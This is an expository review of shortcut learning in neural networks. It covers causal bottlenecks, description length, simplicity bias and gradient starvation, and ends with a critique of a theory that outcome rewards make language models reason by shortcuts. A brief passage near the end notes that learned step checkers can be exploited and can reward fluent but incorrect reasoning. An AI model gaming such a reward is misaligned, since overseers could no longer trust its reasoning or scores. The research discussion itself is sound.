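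Wang and Jordan assume that people label pictures only by looking at them, so nothing confounds picture and label. But pixels are strongly correlated. Real photographs occupy a small part of the space of possible pixel values, and outside it the data provide no information about the label. They give this as a reason why networks can learn spurious correlations and then fail on new data.

Wang and Jordan's solution assumes that pixels are correlated because of an unrecorded common cause, such as the overall design of the picture, which a statistical model can recover from the pixels. They then compare pictures with and without a feature while holding the common cause fixed. This requires every value of the pixels that the representation uses to be possible given the common cause. That cannot hold if the representation uses all the pixels, and Wang and Jordan say it is more plausible for a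 few pixels far apart. But a cow's outline is hard to recognise from a few scattered pixels. And if the common cause determines both animal and background, and cows never stand on sand, the condition fails however few pixels the representation uses.

### Restricting what the bottleneck receives

Another approach keeps the ordinary objective but withholds some of the input. Javidian (2026) takes this approach in *Causally-Aware Information Bottleneck for Domain Adaptation* to predict a target variable measured in one environment but not in another. The encoder receives only the target's Markov blanket, which consists of its direct causes, its direct effects and the other direct causes of those effects. Given the blanket, the remaining variables add no information about the target. Javidian assumes that the target's distribution given its blanket is the same in both environments.

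His opening example has a few causes of the label and many proxies that depend on those causes. In the new environment, the proxies' relation to the causes changes sign. A bottleneck restricted to the causes reached an R² of 0.82 in that environment, while one that received all the variables scored −15.89. An R² of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than always guessing the mean.

Javidian proves that, when all the variables are jointly Gaussian, restricting the input to the blanket loses nothing at any level of compression. The label is independent of the proxies given its causes, so the best linear predictor puts no weight on the proxies. With unlimited data, the unrestricted bottleneck would therefore have ignored them too. Javidian attributes its failure to the proxies dominating it, but the failure must come from estimating the solution with a finite sample or from some detail of the implementation.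 The restriction is still useful because it removes many variables that a learner could otherwise fit by accident.

In a larger test, Javidian simulated a network of 64 genetic variables and traits and shifted the distributions of three of them. *Causal Domain Adaptation* (Javidian, 2026), a shorter paper on the same method, reports an R² of 0.57 for the linear bottleneck restricted to the blanket and −1.77 for an ordinary neural network. A neural version of the restricted bottleneck scored 0.12, about the same as a bottleneck method designed for invariance that doesn't use the graph. Both restricted versions received the same variables, so much of the linear version's advantage probably came from the data being linear and Gaussian.

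Results on real measurements are mixed. Javidian trained the methods on 853 immune cells under one chemical stimulus and tested them on 913 cells under another, predicting the activity of each of ten proteins. The linear restricted bottleneck reached an R² of 0.92 for one protein and −0.25 for another. For four of the ten, a standard Bayesian network fitted to the first group of cells did equally well.

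A Markov blanket can also contain shortcuts, because it includes the label's effects. In Colored MNIST, one of these effects is the colour, so a bottleneck restricted to the blanket could use it and fail when the colours reversed. Such a reversal violates Javidian's assumption. He suggests using only the label's direct causes when the downstream relations are unstable, which in this example would leave only the digit. But deciding when to do this requires knowing the graph and which of its arrows are unstable.

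### An assumed split in graph data

Some methods learn which part of the input to treat as causal. *GCIB*, by Du, Wang and colleagues, applies the causal bottleneck to graphs, such as molecules, with atoms as points and bonds as lines between them. A neural network scores every line. The highest-scoring lines, up to a set share, form the "causal" part of the graph, and the rest form the "non-causal" part.

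The method then encodes both parts and imitates an intervention by pairing the non-causal part of one graph with the causal part of another, chosen at random. It trains a classifier to predict the label of the graph that supplied the causal part. If the split is right, this breaks the correlation between the shortcut and the causal feature, much as pasting cows onto random backgrounds would.

If the split is wrong, the same procedure strengthens the shortcut. Suppose the network assigns the background of each picture to the causal part and the animal to the non-causal part. The procedure then pairs each background with random animals and keeps the original label, which trains the classifier to ignore the animal. When animal and background always match in training, both the correct split and the wrong one allow perfect predictions on the re-paired examples. The "intervention" is therefore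 an operation on the network's own representations, and its causal meaning depends on whether the split is correct.

Du and colleagues used artificial graphs in which they could vary how strongly an irrelevant part correlated with the label. Their accuracy figures are consistent with a split that is often useful but not reliable.

| Strength of bias | Ordinary training | Best competing method | GCIB |
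|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 44.3% | 73.2% | 75.1% |
| 0.5 | 40.1% | 70.6% | 71.4% |
| 0.8 | 38.7% | 53.5% | 55.1% |

GCIB does much better than ordinary training at every level of bias, but its accuracy falls by 20 points as the bias increases. The best competing method also combines a bottleneck with a search for a causal subgraph, and GCIB beats it by at most 1.9 points, about as much as the variation Du and colleagues report for each result.

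### Finding the variables in pixels or text

The mouse experiment started with four named mutations and a recorded strain. With a photograph or a document, someone first has to find which functions of the pixels or words correspond to such variables.

Some researchers hoped that a network could find the features without labels by learning a disentangled representation, in which each coordinate describes a separate aspect of the picture. Early methods tried to achieve this by making the coordinates statistically independent. Wang and Jordan cite a result by Locatello and colleagues (2019) that independence is not enough, because more than one representation can have independent coordinates.

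A rotation illustrates the problem. Suppose that two independent, normally distributed factors with mean 0 and variance 1 generate every picture, a for the animal and b for the background. Define

a′ = (a + b)/√2 and b′ = (a − b)/√2.

The rotated coordinates a′ and b′ are also independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. A generator that first reverses the rotation can produce the same pictures from a′ and b′ as the original produced from a and b. Each new coordinate mixes animal and background, but we cannot tell from unlabelled pictures, however many we have, which pair is right. The same construction works for other continuous distributions, since we can first rescale each factor to make it normal and then reverse the rescaling afterwards.

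Wang and Jordan instead require that every value of one factor occur with every value of the others. This holds if no factor affects another and their common causes make some combinations rare but none impossible. Two factors that each range from −1 to 1 fill a square. After the rotation above they fill a diamond, in which a′ can reach its maximum only when b′ is zero, so the requirement rules out the rotated pair. It can't rule out a rotation of normally distributed factors, which have no limits and fill the whole plane before and after. It also fails for an exact shortcut, because if no cow ever stands on sand, the true factors of animal and background violate the requirement.

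Paired pictures provide a stronger clue. Suppose someone photographs each animal twice, against independently chosen backgrounds, and requires the representation to be the same for both pictures. The representation then cannot record the background. If it must also keep as much information as possible, it will record whatever the two pictures share, including the animal. Randomly recolouring the digits in Colored MNIST would remove the colour in the same way. These pairs work because the person who made them chose what to vary and what to keep, and that choice, rather than the compression, separates the shortcut from the causal feature.

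A known intervention can show which way a causal arrow points. Suppose that animals and backgrounds are correlated, and a photographer then chooses each background by tossing a coin. The correlation disappears if the animal normally determines the background, but remains if the background determines the animal, as when good grass leads farmers to keep cows.

Data from several environments are weaker evidence than this when nobody knows what changed between them. Liang, Buchholz and Schölkopf (2025), in *Algorithmic causal structure emerging through compression*, explain that a new environment could in principle result from changes to every variable at once, and its data would then provide no information about the original mechanisms. Unless we restrict the possible distributions or know which variables were intervened on, the data can only narrow the choice to a set of causal graphs that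 imply the same independences.

### Compression across many environments

To determine what we can still conclude in that situation, Liang and colleagues propose compressing the data from all environments together and counting the length of the model as well as the length of the data encoded with it. The ordinary bottleneck ignores the model's length. A model that stores one rule and reuses it in every environment may be much shorter than one that stores a separate copy for each.

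Suppose that ten countries differ in their share of cows, but that each animal, cow or camel, appears on grass at the same rate in every country. A model that runs from animal to background needs 12 numbers, which are the ten shares of cows and the probability of grass for each animal. A model that runs from background to animal needs a share of grass for each country and the probability of a cow on each of the two backgrounds. Those two probabilities depend on the local share of cows, so each country needs its own pair, and the total is 30 numbers. The two models describe the data equally well, but the one that follows the causal direction is shorter.

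The saving depends on how much changes between environments. If the share of cows stays the same and their choice of background varies, the two directions usually need 21 and 30 numbers. If everything varies, both need 30. The saving therefore relies on the assumption that few mechanisms change at a time, which Liang and colleagues call sparse mechanism shift. Coincidences can also remove the saving. In the cow and camel model, half the animals are cows and half the backgrounds are grass whatever the value of p, so when only p varies, both directions need equally many numbers.

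Liang and colleagues prove that minimising total length favours causal factorisations and the sparsest changes, but only under some ways of encoding models. Their ideal measure, the length of the shortest program that produces the data, is not computable, so they use upper bounds that depend on a chosen encoding. They also use a weaker sense of "cause", in which one variable "algorithmically causes" another if the selected program computes the second from the first and not the reverse. This definition describes only the program, and there is no true graph to compare it against. They hypothesise that the same process might give large language models causal structure.

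Dittrich and Kinne (2025), in *The Information-Theoretic Imperative and Compression Efficiency*, apply a similar argument to shortcuts. A model that relies on an unstable correlation needs extra bits to encode each exception, and they expect the number of extra bits to grow roughly in proportion to how often environments reverse the correlation. A stable feature may take longer to describe, but its description is encoded only once. They therefore predict a threshold beyond which using the stable feature takes fewer bits in total.

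Suppose a rule based on the animal's shape takes 10,000 more bits to describe than one based on the background. At p = 0.9, the background leaves 0.469 bits of uncertainty about each label and the shape leaves none, so the shape rule gives a shorter total description after about 21,300 pictures. If only one picture in 1,000 is an exception, that number rises to about 877,000. In an environment where the correlation has reversed, a model that still relies on the background needs 3.0 bits per label, so the shape rule gives a shorter total after about 3,300 pictures.

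Dittrich and Kinne claim that the stable features will be causal if two conditions hold. The environments must vary in ways that resemble many different interventions, and the world's mechanisms must be roughly modular, so that one can change without the others. If the environments don't vary in this way, a stable feature may be an effect of the label, like the tumour's shadow.

An exact shortcut has no exceptions to encode. If every cow in every environment stands on grass, a rule based on the background needs no extra bits at any sample size, so the rule with the shorter description is preferred. With the lengths supposed above, the background rule is shorter by 10,000 bits.

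## Why would a network prefer the easier of two predictive features?

The information bottleneck favors neither shape nor background when the two always match in training, because it doesn't measure how hard each is to compute from pixels. A network might learn to detect green from a few dozen pictures but need thousands to learn the outline of a cow. A theory of which feature the network uses therefore also has to account for how hard each feature is to learn.

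### Information that a model can use

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, illustrate the gap with encrypted messages. An intercepted message has high mutual information with the enemy's plans, because unlimited computation could decrypt it, but a reader who cannot decrypt it learns almost nothing. They therefore measure information relative to a set V of prediction rules that the reader is able to use. Let H_V(Y|X) be the lowest average log loss that a rule in V can achieve when predicting Y from X, and H_V(Y) the lowest without X. The usable information is

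I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|X).

If V contains every possible rule, this is ordinary mutual information.

*The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) includes a small data set that shows how far mutual information and usable information can differ. The label is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One feature equals the label. A second feature is 0 when the label is −1, and is +1 or −1 at random when the label is +1. Each feature determines the label, so each carries 1 bit of mutual information with it. Suppose V contains only linear rules, in which the evidence for a label rises or falls steadily with the feature. The first feature still provides 1 bit of usable information, but the second provides none, because any slope that helps at +1 does equal harm at −1. Squaring the second feature raises its usable information from 0 to 1 bit. Processing a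 feature can never increase its mutual information with the label, so Xu and colleagues argue that mutual information is a poor measure for representation learning, which consists of such processing.

Usable information separates features that a model can compute from those it can't. But a network with a hidden layer can compute both of these features, so if V is the set of such networks, each feature again provides 1 bit. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) notes that what a learner can use also depends on its inductive biases, its built-in tendencies towards some solutions over others. To compare two features that a network can compute, we need a graded measure of difficulty.

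### Bits for the rule and bits for the labels

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, use description length. Suppose you want to send someone the labels of N pictures that they already have. You first send a prediction rule p, which takes L(p) bits, and then the labels themselves, encoded with the rule's predictions. A label to which the rule gave probability p(y|x) takes −log₂ p(y|x) bits. The expected total is

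L(p) + N × [H(Y|X) + D(p)],

where D(p) is the excess loss, the average number of bits per label that the rule needs beyond the best possible predictor. H(Y|X) is the same for every rule, so the best rule is the one with the lowest L(p) + N × D(p).

The usual argument for preferring short rules is that there are few of them. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) points out that at most 2^k predictors can have a description of k bits or fewer. The chance that any of them fits N random coin tosses is at most 2^(k − N), so a short rule that fits many labels has probably found a real pattern. This argument doesn't rule out shortcuts, because they are also real patterns in the training distribution.

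Let L_C and D_C be the two costs of a rule that uses the causal feature, and L_S and D_S those of a rule that uses the shortcut. The totals are equal when L_C + N × D_C = L_S + N × D_S, which gives

N* = (L_C − L_S) / (D_S − D_C).

The numerator of N* is how many more bits it takes to describe the causal rule, and the denominator is how many bits that rule saves per example. Suppose the shape rule is 2,000 bits longer than the background rule (an invented figure). At a 90% match, it saves 0.469 bits per label, so N* is 2,000/0.469, or about 4,260 pictures.

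Marty and colleagues describe two scenarios. In the first, the causal rule is longer than the shortcut rule but predicts better, so N* is the minimum amount of data, N_min, at which the causal rule gives the shorter total. In the second, the alternative is an even longer rule that identifies which environment each picture comes from and then uses that environment's correlations. This rule predicts better than the causal rule in training but can fail in a new environment. With enough data, its better predictions in training outweigh its extra length, which sets an upper limit, N_max. The causal rule gives the shortest total only if N_min is below N_max and the amount of data falls between them.

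### Measuring description length by learning speed

The number of parameters is a poor measure of L(p) because the same network can implement a simple rule or a complicated one. The length of the shortest program cannot be computed, so Marty and colleagues use prequential coding, which Blier and Ollivier (2018) applied to deep networks in *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models*.

The sender and receiver agree in advance on an architecture and a training procedure. The sender encodes the first label with the predictions of the untrained network. Both sides then train on that label, use the updated network for the second label, and so on. The sender never transmits any parameters, but the receiver ends up with the trained network as well as the labels. Marty and colleagues count the bits spent beyond the final network's own loss as the length of the rule:

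L(p_N) ≈ Σ [loss of p_i on label i − loss of p_N on label i],

where p_i is the network trained on the labels before the i-th.

For example, suppose that a network's loss averages 1 bit per label over the first 100 labels, 0.6 over the next 100 and 0.5 over the next 200, and then settles at 0.469. The loss in excess of 0.469 adds up to 53 + 13 + 6 = 72 bits, which is the length of the network's rule. By this measure, a simple rule is one that the network learns from few examples. Blier and Ollivier used this method to encode the training labels of a standard set of handwritten digits in 4,100 bits, about 2% of their uncompressed length, with a network that reached 99.5% accuracy on test images.

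Prequential code length depends on the learner, so *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) treats it as the information in a data set relative to a learning algorithm. According to *A Complexity-Based Theory of Compositionality* (2024), it approximates the true joint complexity of data and model only when prequential coding compresses both well. If a programmer could write a rule in 50 bits but a network needed 10,000 examples to learn it, the prequential estimate would be far above 50 bits.

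In *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) support the estimate by proving that, when a network fits its training labels almost perfectly, the expected excess of the prequential code over the final network's training loss is an upper bound on the description length of the trained parameters. They also connect this length to the bottleneck. When a network learns its encoder from the same examples that it encodes, the usual compression term omits how much the encoder depends on those examples, and the description length of the parameters bounds the omitted amount. In their experiments on photographs, the excess and the gap between training and test error had correlations above 0.9. But that gap is measured on new examples from the same distribution, where a shortcut works as well as it did in training, so a network that quickly learned to use the background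 would have a low excess and a small gap.

### Coloured digits with watermarks

Marty and colleagues tested their theory on a version of Colored MNIST in which they could vary the share of flipped labels. Each picture belongs to one of two environments. In the first, label 0 goes with green and label 1 with red, and in the second the colours are swapped. The last column of pixels can also hold a watermark, a random pattern from a bank that belongs to one environment only.

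The first scenario has no wrong labels or watermarks, and three quarters of the pictures are in one environment. Colour therefore predicts the label correctly 75% of the time and leaves 0.81 bits of uncertainty per label, while the digit leaves none. In the second scenario, the environments are equally common, 15% of the labels are flipped, and each environment has 50 watermarks. Neither colour nor watermark alone carries any information about the label. Together they determine it completely, including the wrong labels, because the watermark identifies the environment and the environment determines which label each colour goes with. To use this, a network has to learn which environment each of the 100 watermarks belongs to.

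They estimated the length of each rule by training networks on data in which they had shuffled every other feature. They also trained small networks on unshuffled data at many sample sizes. To see what these networks relied on, they shuffled one feature at a time across the test pictures and measured the drop in accuracy. In the first scenario, networks relied on colour when data were scarce and on the digit when they were plentiful. In the second, networks relied most on the digit at intermediate sample sizes, then shifted to the watermark as data increased, which made them less robust. Marty and colleagues suggest that limiting the data can sometimes act as a safeguard, and that pretraining on varied data may help by making the causal rule easier to learn.

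They then varied the noise and the number of watermarks. The network switched to the digit earlier when the colours were noisier, and switched away from it earlier when the digit labels were noisier. More watermarks should delay the second switch, since the longer rule then takes more bits. Across all configurations, the predicted and observed crossover sizes correlated at 0.976. The points also lie close to the line of equality, so the predictions were not all wrong by the same factor, an error that correlation would not detect. The evidence comes from one type of small network and simple images, because every point on a learning curve requires training a network from scratch.

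The theory compares rules that use separate sets of features, so it predicts abrupt switches between them. But the networks changed gradually, and Marty and colleagues acknowledge that a hybrid rule may do best near a crossover. Hybrids could change more than the shape of the transition. Suppose that three quarters of the pictures come from one environment, 15% of the labels are wrong and the watermarks are present. The lengths in this table are invented, and the losses follow from the set-up.

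| Features used | Length of rule | Loss per label |
|---|---|---|
| Colour | 100 bits | 0.81 bits |
| Digit | 1,500 bits | 0.61 bits |
| Digit and colour | 1,600 bits | 0.51 bits |
| Colour and watermark | 12,000 bits | 0 bits |

When the candidate rules include a hybrid of digit and colour, the digit rule never gives the shortest total. The colour rule does up to about 5,000 examples, and the hybrid does from there to about 20,300. If the hybrid is left out, the digit rule gives the shortest total between about 7,000 and 17,200 examples. The hybrid is fairly safe in this case because it follows the digit, the more reliable feature, whenever digit and colour disagree.

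### When more data bring a switch

Adding the causal feature C to a rule that already uses the shortcut S saves I(Y;C|S) bits per label, which is zero when S screens C off from the label. The crossover for adding C is therefore

N* = (extra description length) / I(Y;C|S).

The table applies this to cows and camels, again with an invented extra length of 2,000 bits for the shape.

| Pictures in which background matches animal | Saving per label | Pictures needed | Mismatches among them |
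|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.469 bits | 4,260 | 426 |
| 99% | 0.081 bits | 24,800 | 248 |
| 99.9% | 0.011 bits | 175,000 | 175 |
| 100% | 0 bits | No number is enough | 0 |

When the match is closer, the switch requires more pictures but fewer exceptions. This is because each exception adds more bits under the background rule, from 3.3 bits at a 90% match to 10 bits at 99.9%.

When the background matches the label exactly, the background rule keeps the shorter description length however many pictures of the same kind we add. The claim that more data cannot repair a language model's reasoning depends on the match being exact. If it is even slightly imperfect, enough data can in principle make the shape rule's description length shorter. The information bottleneck ranks two equally predictive features equally, whereas description length favours the one that is easier to learn. It would favour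 shape if the animals had a simple outline and the backgrounds were hard to tell apart.

In the binary version of Colored MNIST, where colour predicts the label correctly 90% of the time and the digit 75%, a rule that uses only the digit never gives a shorter total description than one that uses only colour. Adding the digit to colour saves 0.07 bits per label. If the combined rule takes 2,000 more bits to describe, it gives the shorter total description after about 28,600 examples, but it still always predicts the label that colour indicates.

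### Does ordinary training find short descriptions?

Marty and colleagues model the network as a learner that minimises total description length, but networks are usually trained to minimise the log loss instead, often with a penalty on large weights. In *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks*, Abudy, Well and colleagues (2025) tested how this usual objective affects a rule that is already perfect. They continued to optimise small recurrent networks that exactly predicted artificial languages, such as strings of matched brackets.

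When the objective included description length, a genetic search left the bracket network at 113 bits, with a test loss within 0.1% of the optimum. When the objective instead penalized squared weights, the selected network grew to 1,140 bits and its test loss was 10.7% above the optimum. Gradient descent with standard penalties also drifted away from the perfect networks. These results count against the idea that training finds the shortest rule. But Abudy and colleagues measured length by encoding the network's structure and weights, not by learning speed, so the results don't show whether learning speed predicts which feature a network uses.

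Gradient descent is also sensitive to quantities that hardly affect the length of a rule, such as a feature's numerical scale. If we divide a feature by 100, its mutual information with the label stays the same, and a written rule can compensate with a weight 100 times as large, which adds about 7 bits to its length. Under plain gradient descent, however, the gradient on that weight is 100 times smaller, and each change in the weight has 100 times less effect on the output. The network therefore initially learns the feature 10,000 times more slowly.

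Researchers call a feature "available" when a model can extract it easily. *Fidelity-Aware Data Composition for Robust Robot Generalization* (Tong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) credits Hermann and colleagues (2024) with showing that deep nonlinear networks can favour an available feature over a more predictive one. Description length also allows this preference, but only below the crossover. A prequential estimate of description length would also reflect the effect of scale, because it measures how quickly the network itself learns.

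Another difference comes from margins. Nagarajan and colleagues found that a widest-margin classifier can use the background even when the causal features separate the classes perfectly. The widest-margin method chooses the smallest weights that keep every example at a given distance from the boundary, and fitting more examples through the causal features takes larger weights. If the background helps classify the majority, the causal features have to classify only the few exceptions on their own, which takes smaller weights. Nagarajan and colleagues call this difference in required weights a geometric skew. A large skew forces the classifier to put substantial weight on the background, while a negligible one keeps that weight small. By contrast, once there is enough data to justify the length of a causal rule that determines the label, adding the background to it only makes the description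 longer.

They also identify a statistical skew, in which gradient descent is slow to correct an early reliance on the background. A model with two weights shows how slow this can be. Code shape and background as +1 for a cow and −1 for a camel, let them match in 90% of pictures, and give them weights a and b. Matching pictures push both weights up, while mismatched ones push a up and b down. Once the model is confident, the pushes on b balance when

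0.9 e^−(a + b) = 0.1 e^−(a − b),

which gives b = ½ ln 9, or about 1.1. The weight on the shape keeps growing, but only with the logarithm of training time. For b to fall from a fifth of a to a tenth of a, training has to last about 243 times as long. More pictures with the same share of mismatches would not change this. The background soon stops affecting the model's answers, but it continues to affect its probabilities. Description length has no term for training time, so it cannot predict how the balance shifts during training.

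### Simplicity bias

"Simplicity bias" is the tendency of ordinary training to find simple rules. Shah and colleagues made it measurable with artificial features of known complexity. They call a feature simpler if its best decision boundary has fewer linear pieces. A linear feature needs only one threshold to separate the two labels, while a banded feature, in which the labels alternate along the scale, needs six thresholds for seven bands.

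In one data set, the label could be predicted from a single linear feature or from any of 49 five-band features. The trained networks used only the linear one. Shuffling it across examples reduced their performance to chance, while shuffling all the others together had no effect. The result was the same with 249 five-band features. Shah and colleagues then stacked a handwritten 0 or 1 on a photograph of a car or a truck. Four standard image networks used only the digit, although a network trained on the photographs alone reached 95.4% accuracy. In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) note that such demonstrations used partly artificial data because "feature" had no general definition. They give a rigorous definition for networks with a single hidden layer.

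Description length predicts these results, because once the simple feature predicts the label, the other features cannot shorten the description further. It is harder for description length to explain another experiment, in which Shah and colleagues combined a linear feature that was right only 95% of the time with seven-band features that determined the label. The networks reached about 95% accuracy on test data, which fell to 50% when the linear feature was shuffled. Without the linear feature, the same networks learned the bands from the same number of examples and reached 100%.

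Whether this contradicts the description-length account depends on how we measure length. The noisy feature gives no information about the label in 10% of the examples, so it leaves an average of 0.1 bits per label to encode, or 4,000 bits over the 40,000 training examples. If we write the rules out, a seven-band rule needs five more thresholds than a linear one. At 10 bits each, that is 50 extra bits, so the seven-band rule should give the shorter total description after about 500 examples. On the prequential measure, however, the rule's length is the loss a network accumulates while learning the bands. If the network stays near chance for the first 5,000 examples, it accumulates close to 5,000 bits on those alone, and the noisy feature should still give the shorter total description at 40,000. We can't tell which case applies from the final accuracy of 100%. We would need the learning curve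 for the bands alone.

The networks classified between 98% and 99.9% of their training examples correctly, more than the 95% they could reach using the linear feature alone. They must have memorised many of the exceptions instead of learning the bands.

### Gradient starvation

A network learns little from examples it already predicts confidently, including exceptions it has memorised. With log loss, each example's influence on the weights is proportional to the probability the network still gives the wrong label. Once a shortcut has raised the probability of the right label from 50% to 99%, the example has a fiftieth of its initial influence, so it provides very little signal for learning any other feature.

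*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term "gradient starvation" for the way frequent features slow the learning of rarer ones. In *Gradient Starvation*, Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020) formally define one feature as starving another if strengthening the first reduces the trained network's response to the second. They prove that the stronger feature starves the weaker in a linearised network with two coupled features, trained on log loss with a weight penalty.

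Two classes of points arranged as interlocking crescents illustrate this preference for the easier feature. When no straight line could separate the classes, the network learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. When the points were shifted slightly so that a straight line could separate them, the network learned to use only the horizontal coordinate. Longer training, a different optimiser and several standard penalties did not restore the curved boundary.

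Pezeshki and colleagues reduced the starvation by penalising large outputs instead of large weights, which stops the network from becoming very confident based on one feature. On Colored MNIST, this raised accuracy on the reversed colours from 23.7% to 68.4%. The network still used colour: when they removed the digits and showed it only the reversed colours, it was right 9.4% of the time, the same as an ordinary network. But it had also learned the digit, and it was unsure enough about the colour for the digit to outweigh it. In a second task, which was to classify hair colour in photographs of faces, the same idea raised accuracy on blond men, who made up 0.85% of the training pictures, from 40% to 83%. Pezeshki and colleagues caution that they tuned the coloured-digit settings on the test environment, so the result shows that the loss function can control which features a network learns,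 but not that the method would work without such access.

This result is hard to derive from description length, because only the penalty had changed, not the data or their information content. One could measure again how hard each feature is to learn under the new penalty. But the penalised network was right on only 70% of its training examples, whereas colour alone would have been right on 85%, so the network is very unlikely to have been giving the shortest description of the training labels.

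Starvation is also a reason to doubt the formula for N*. Marty and colleagues measure how hard the causal feature is to learn with the shortcut shuffled, so the shortcut can't compete with it. If a shortcut slows the learning of the causal feature when both are present, networks should need more data to switch to the causal feature than the formula predicts. The predictions were close on the coloured digits, so any delay there was probably small. Shah and colleagues' networks learned the bands when the linear feature was absent and ignored them when it was present, which is consistent with a large delay.

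## Does shortcut screening explain brittle reasoning in language models?

A language model may solve a mathematics problem but fail when someone changes one of the rules in it. Chen and colleagues use causal models and the information bottleneck to explain such failures. They study reinforcement learning, in which a model writes an answer, receives a reward, and becomes more likely to write answers like those that earned high rewards. An outcome reward depends only on the final answer. A step reward, usually called a process reward, comes from a checker that scores each step of the written reasoning. They argue that outcome rewards cause shortcuts and that step rewards prevent them.

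### The argument

Chen and colleagues treat a problem X as a combination of a causal feature C, a shortcut S and irrelevant noise. C is the logical structure needed to derive the answer, such as the arithmetic operations. S is a pattern that correlates with the right answer only in training, such as particular variable names or the length of a sentence. The reward R is 1 if the model's answer is correct and 0 otherwise.

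Their first theorem, the shortcut screening theorem, assumes that R is independent of C given S on the training distribution (R ⊥ C | S) and that S is much easier to learn than C. A feature's difficulty is the smallest number of examples from which a randomly initialised model could learn it to a given accuracy. Under these assumptions, the theorem states that outcome training "admits" a representation Z ≈ h(S) that depends only on the shortcut, earns the reward and satisfies I(Z;C|S) = 0.

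The second theorem is about new problems. Semantic coverage, η, is roughly the share of the reasoning space in which the training shortcut still works. The theorem gives a lower bound on the loss:

loss on new problems ≥ (1 − η) δ,

where δ is a positive minimum loss on problems where the shortcut fails. The bound does not contain the number of training examples, so Chen and colleagues conclude that more data of the same kind may not repair a model's reasoning.

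The third theorem, on step rewards, assumes that a shortcut goes directly from problem to answer, so a model that relies on it cannot produce valid steps in between. When every step is rewarded, shortcut solutions therefore lose reward, and the best solution has to use C.

### A reward that depends on the model

R records whether the model's own answer is right, so whether R ⊥ C | S holds depends on the model as well as the training data. Take three classifiers in the cow and camel model, where the background matches the animal in 90% of pictures. The first uses the animal's shape and is always right, so R is constant and therefore independent of C given S. The second guesses by coin toss and is right half the time whatever the picture, so the independence holds again. The third uses the background. On a grassy picture it is right only if the animal is a cow, so R depends on C even when S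 is known. Taken literally, then, the assumption holds for the classifier that uses the causal feature and fails for the one that uses the shortcut.

The bottleneck objective has a similar problem, because Chen and colleagues write it with I(Z;R) instead of I(Z;Y). If a model answers every training question correctly, R is constant, so I(Z;R) is zero for every representation. The objective then favours a Z that carries no information, although a model needs information about the question to answer it.

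Replacing R with the correct answer Y fixes both problems. The assumption becomes I(Y;C|S) = 0, which is the condition for exact screening. If C determines Y, this condition holds only if the shortcut S is never wrong in training.

### A shortcut solution exists

The conclusion that I(Z;C|S) = 0 does not depend on the screening assumption. If Z is a function of S, it cannot add information about C once S is known, whatever the data distribution. The screening assumption is needed only to show that such a Z can achieve as much reward as one that also uses C.

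If C and S always match in training, a causal solution Z = h(C) earns the same reward as the shortcut solution. The theorem therefore shows that a shortcut solution exists, but does not show that training will produce it.

The bottleneck scores the two solutions equally, so the proof by Chen and colleagues relies on the learning-cost assumption, which is that training favours the solution that takes less effort to learn. The experiments on simplicity bias make this assumption plausible, but it remains an empirical premise. Chen and colleagues also describe the bottleneck objective as "a conceptual surrogate" for the real training loss. On their project page, they state the result more strongly than in the theorem, saying that outcome training "is driven toward" representations dominated by shortcuts.

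### The coverage bound

The proof of the coverage bound starts from a model whose prediction is f(S), so it assumes that the model uses only the shortcut. Such a model will fail where the shortcut fails, and more examples will not help unless they change what it uses. The proof does not show that the model would keep using only the shortcut, and description length can favour the causal rule once the shortcut has exceptions.

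The formal definition of η also differs from the informal one. Chen and colleagues put two problems in the same class if they require the same causal reasoning. A class counts as covered if some training example has a shortcut value that is not misleading for that class. Suppose every cow in training stands on grass and every camel on sand. All cows form one class and all camels another. Grass is not misleading for cows, nor sand for camels, so both classes are covered and η is 1. The lower bound on the loss is then only zero, although a classifier that uses the background would get every picture wrong if the backgrounds were swapped.

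The informal definition avoids this problem, but it reduces the bound to little more than the claim that a model using only the shortcut fails wherever the shortcut fails.

Chen and colleagues sensibly recommend more varied training data, but this advice doesn't follow from the bound under the informal definition. Adding pictures of cows on sand to the training set would not change how often the background is misleading in new pictures. It would help because the background would no longer perfectly match the animal, so the screening assumption would fail.

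### Can a shortcut produce valid steps?

The stated objective in the step-reward theorem is to maximise the sum of I(Z_t;R_t), where Z_t is a reasoning step and R_t is its reward. This has the same flaw as I(Z;R). If every step is valid, R_t is always 1 and the mutual information is zero. A model whose steps are valid half the time could score up to 1 bit per step, and so score higher than a perfect reasoner. The proof uses a different objective, the expected value of log P(R_t = 1 | Z_t), which is highest when every step is certain to be valid.

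With the second objective, the conclusion follows almost immediately from the premise that shortcuts can't produce valid steps. That premise is plausible for a model that guesses the final answer, since a guess has no derivation. It is less plausible when the model uses the shortcut to choose a step. Suppose every training problem containing the word "altogether" calls for addition. A model that adds whenever the word appears will write "3 + 4 = 7", and a checker will rightly accept the step. The model will fail only on a new problem where the word appears but addition is wrong.

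Step checkers also make mistakes. *VeriGate* (2026) notes that they are usually learned models, which can be biased and exploited, whereas a trustworthy check of the final answer is hard to exploit. *Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that step rewards can favour fluent but incorrect reasoning. For incorrect solutions, it therefore uses step scores only to rank them against each other, so the final answer still dominates the reward.

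Chen and colleagues reply that a checker need not be perfect, as long as its shortcuts differ from the model's. They don't prove this, and it could fail when the model and checker learned from similar text and both associate "altogether" with addition.

### Mathematics with altered rules

To test the theory, Chen and colleagues used problems from MATH, a collection of competition mathematics questions. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote 500 test problems so that each stated a rule that contradicts ordinary mathematics, such as doing addition before multiplication. According to their *Responsible NLP Checklist* (2026), the researchers themselves checked whether the altered problems could still be solved. They removed 28 that could not, leaving 472. An answer to an altered problem counted as correct only if it followed the new rule.

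They compared outcome and step rewards on three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, averaging over five runs.

| Model | Reward | Standard rules | Altered rules | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | Outcome | 68.0% | 38.1% | 29.9 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Step | 69.9% | 58.7% | 11.2 |
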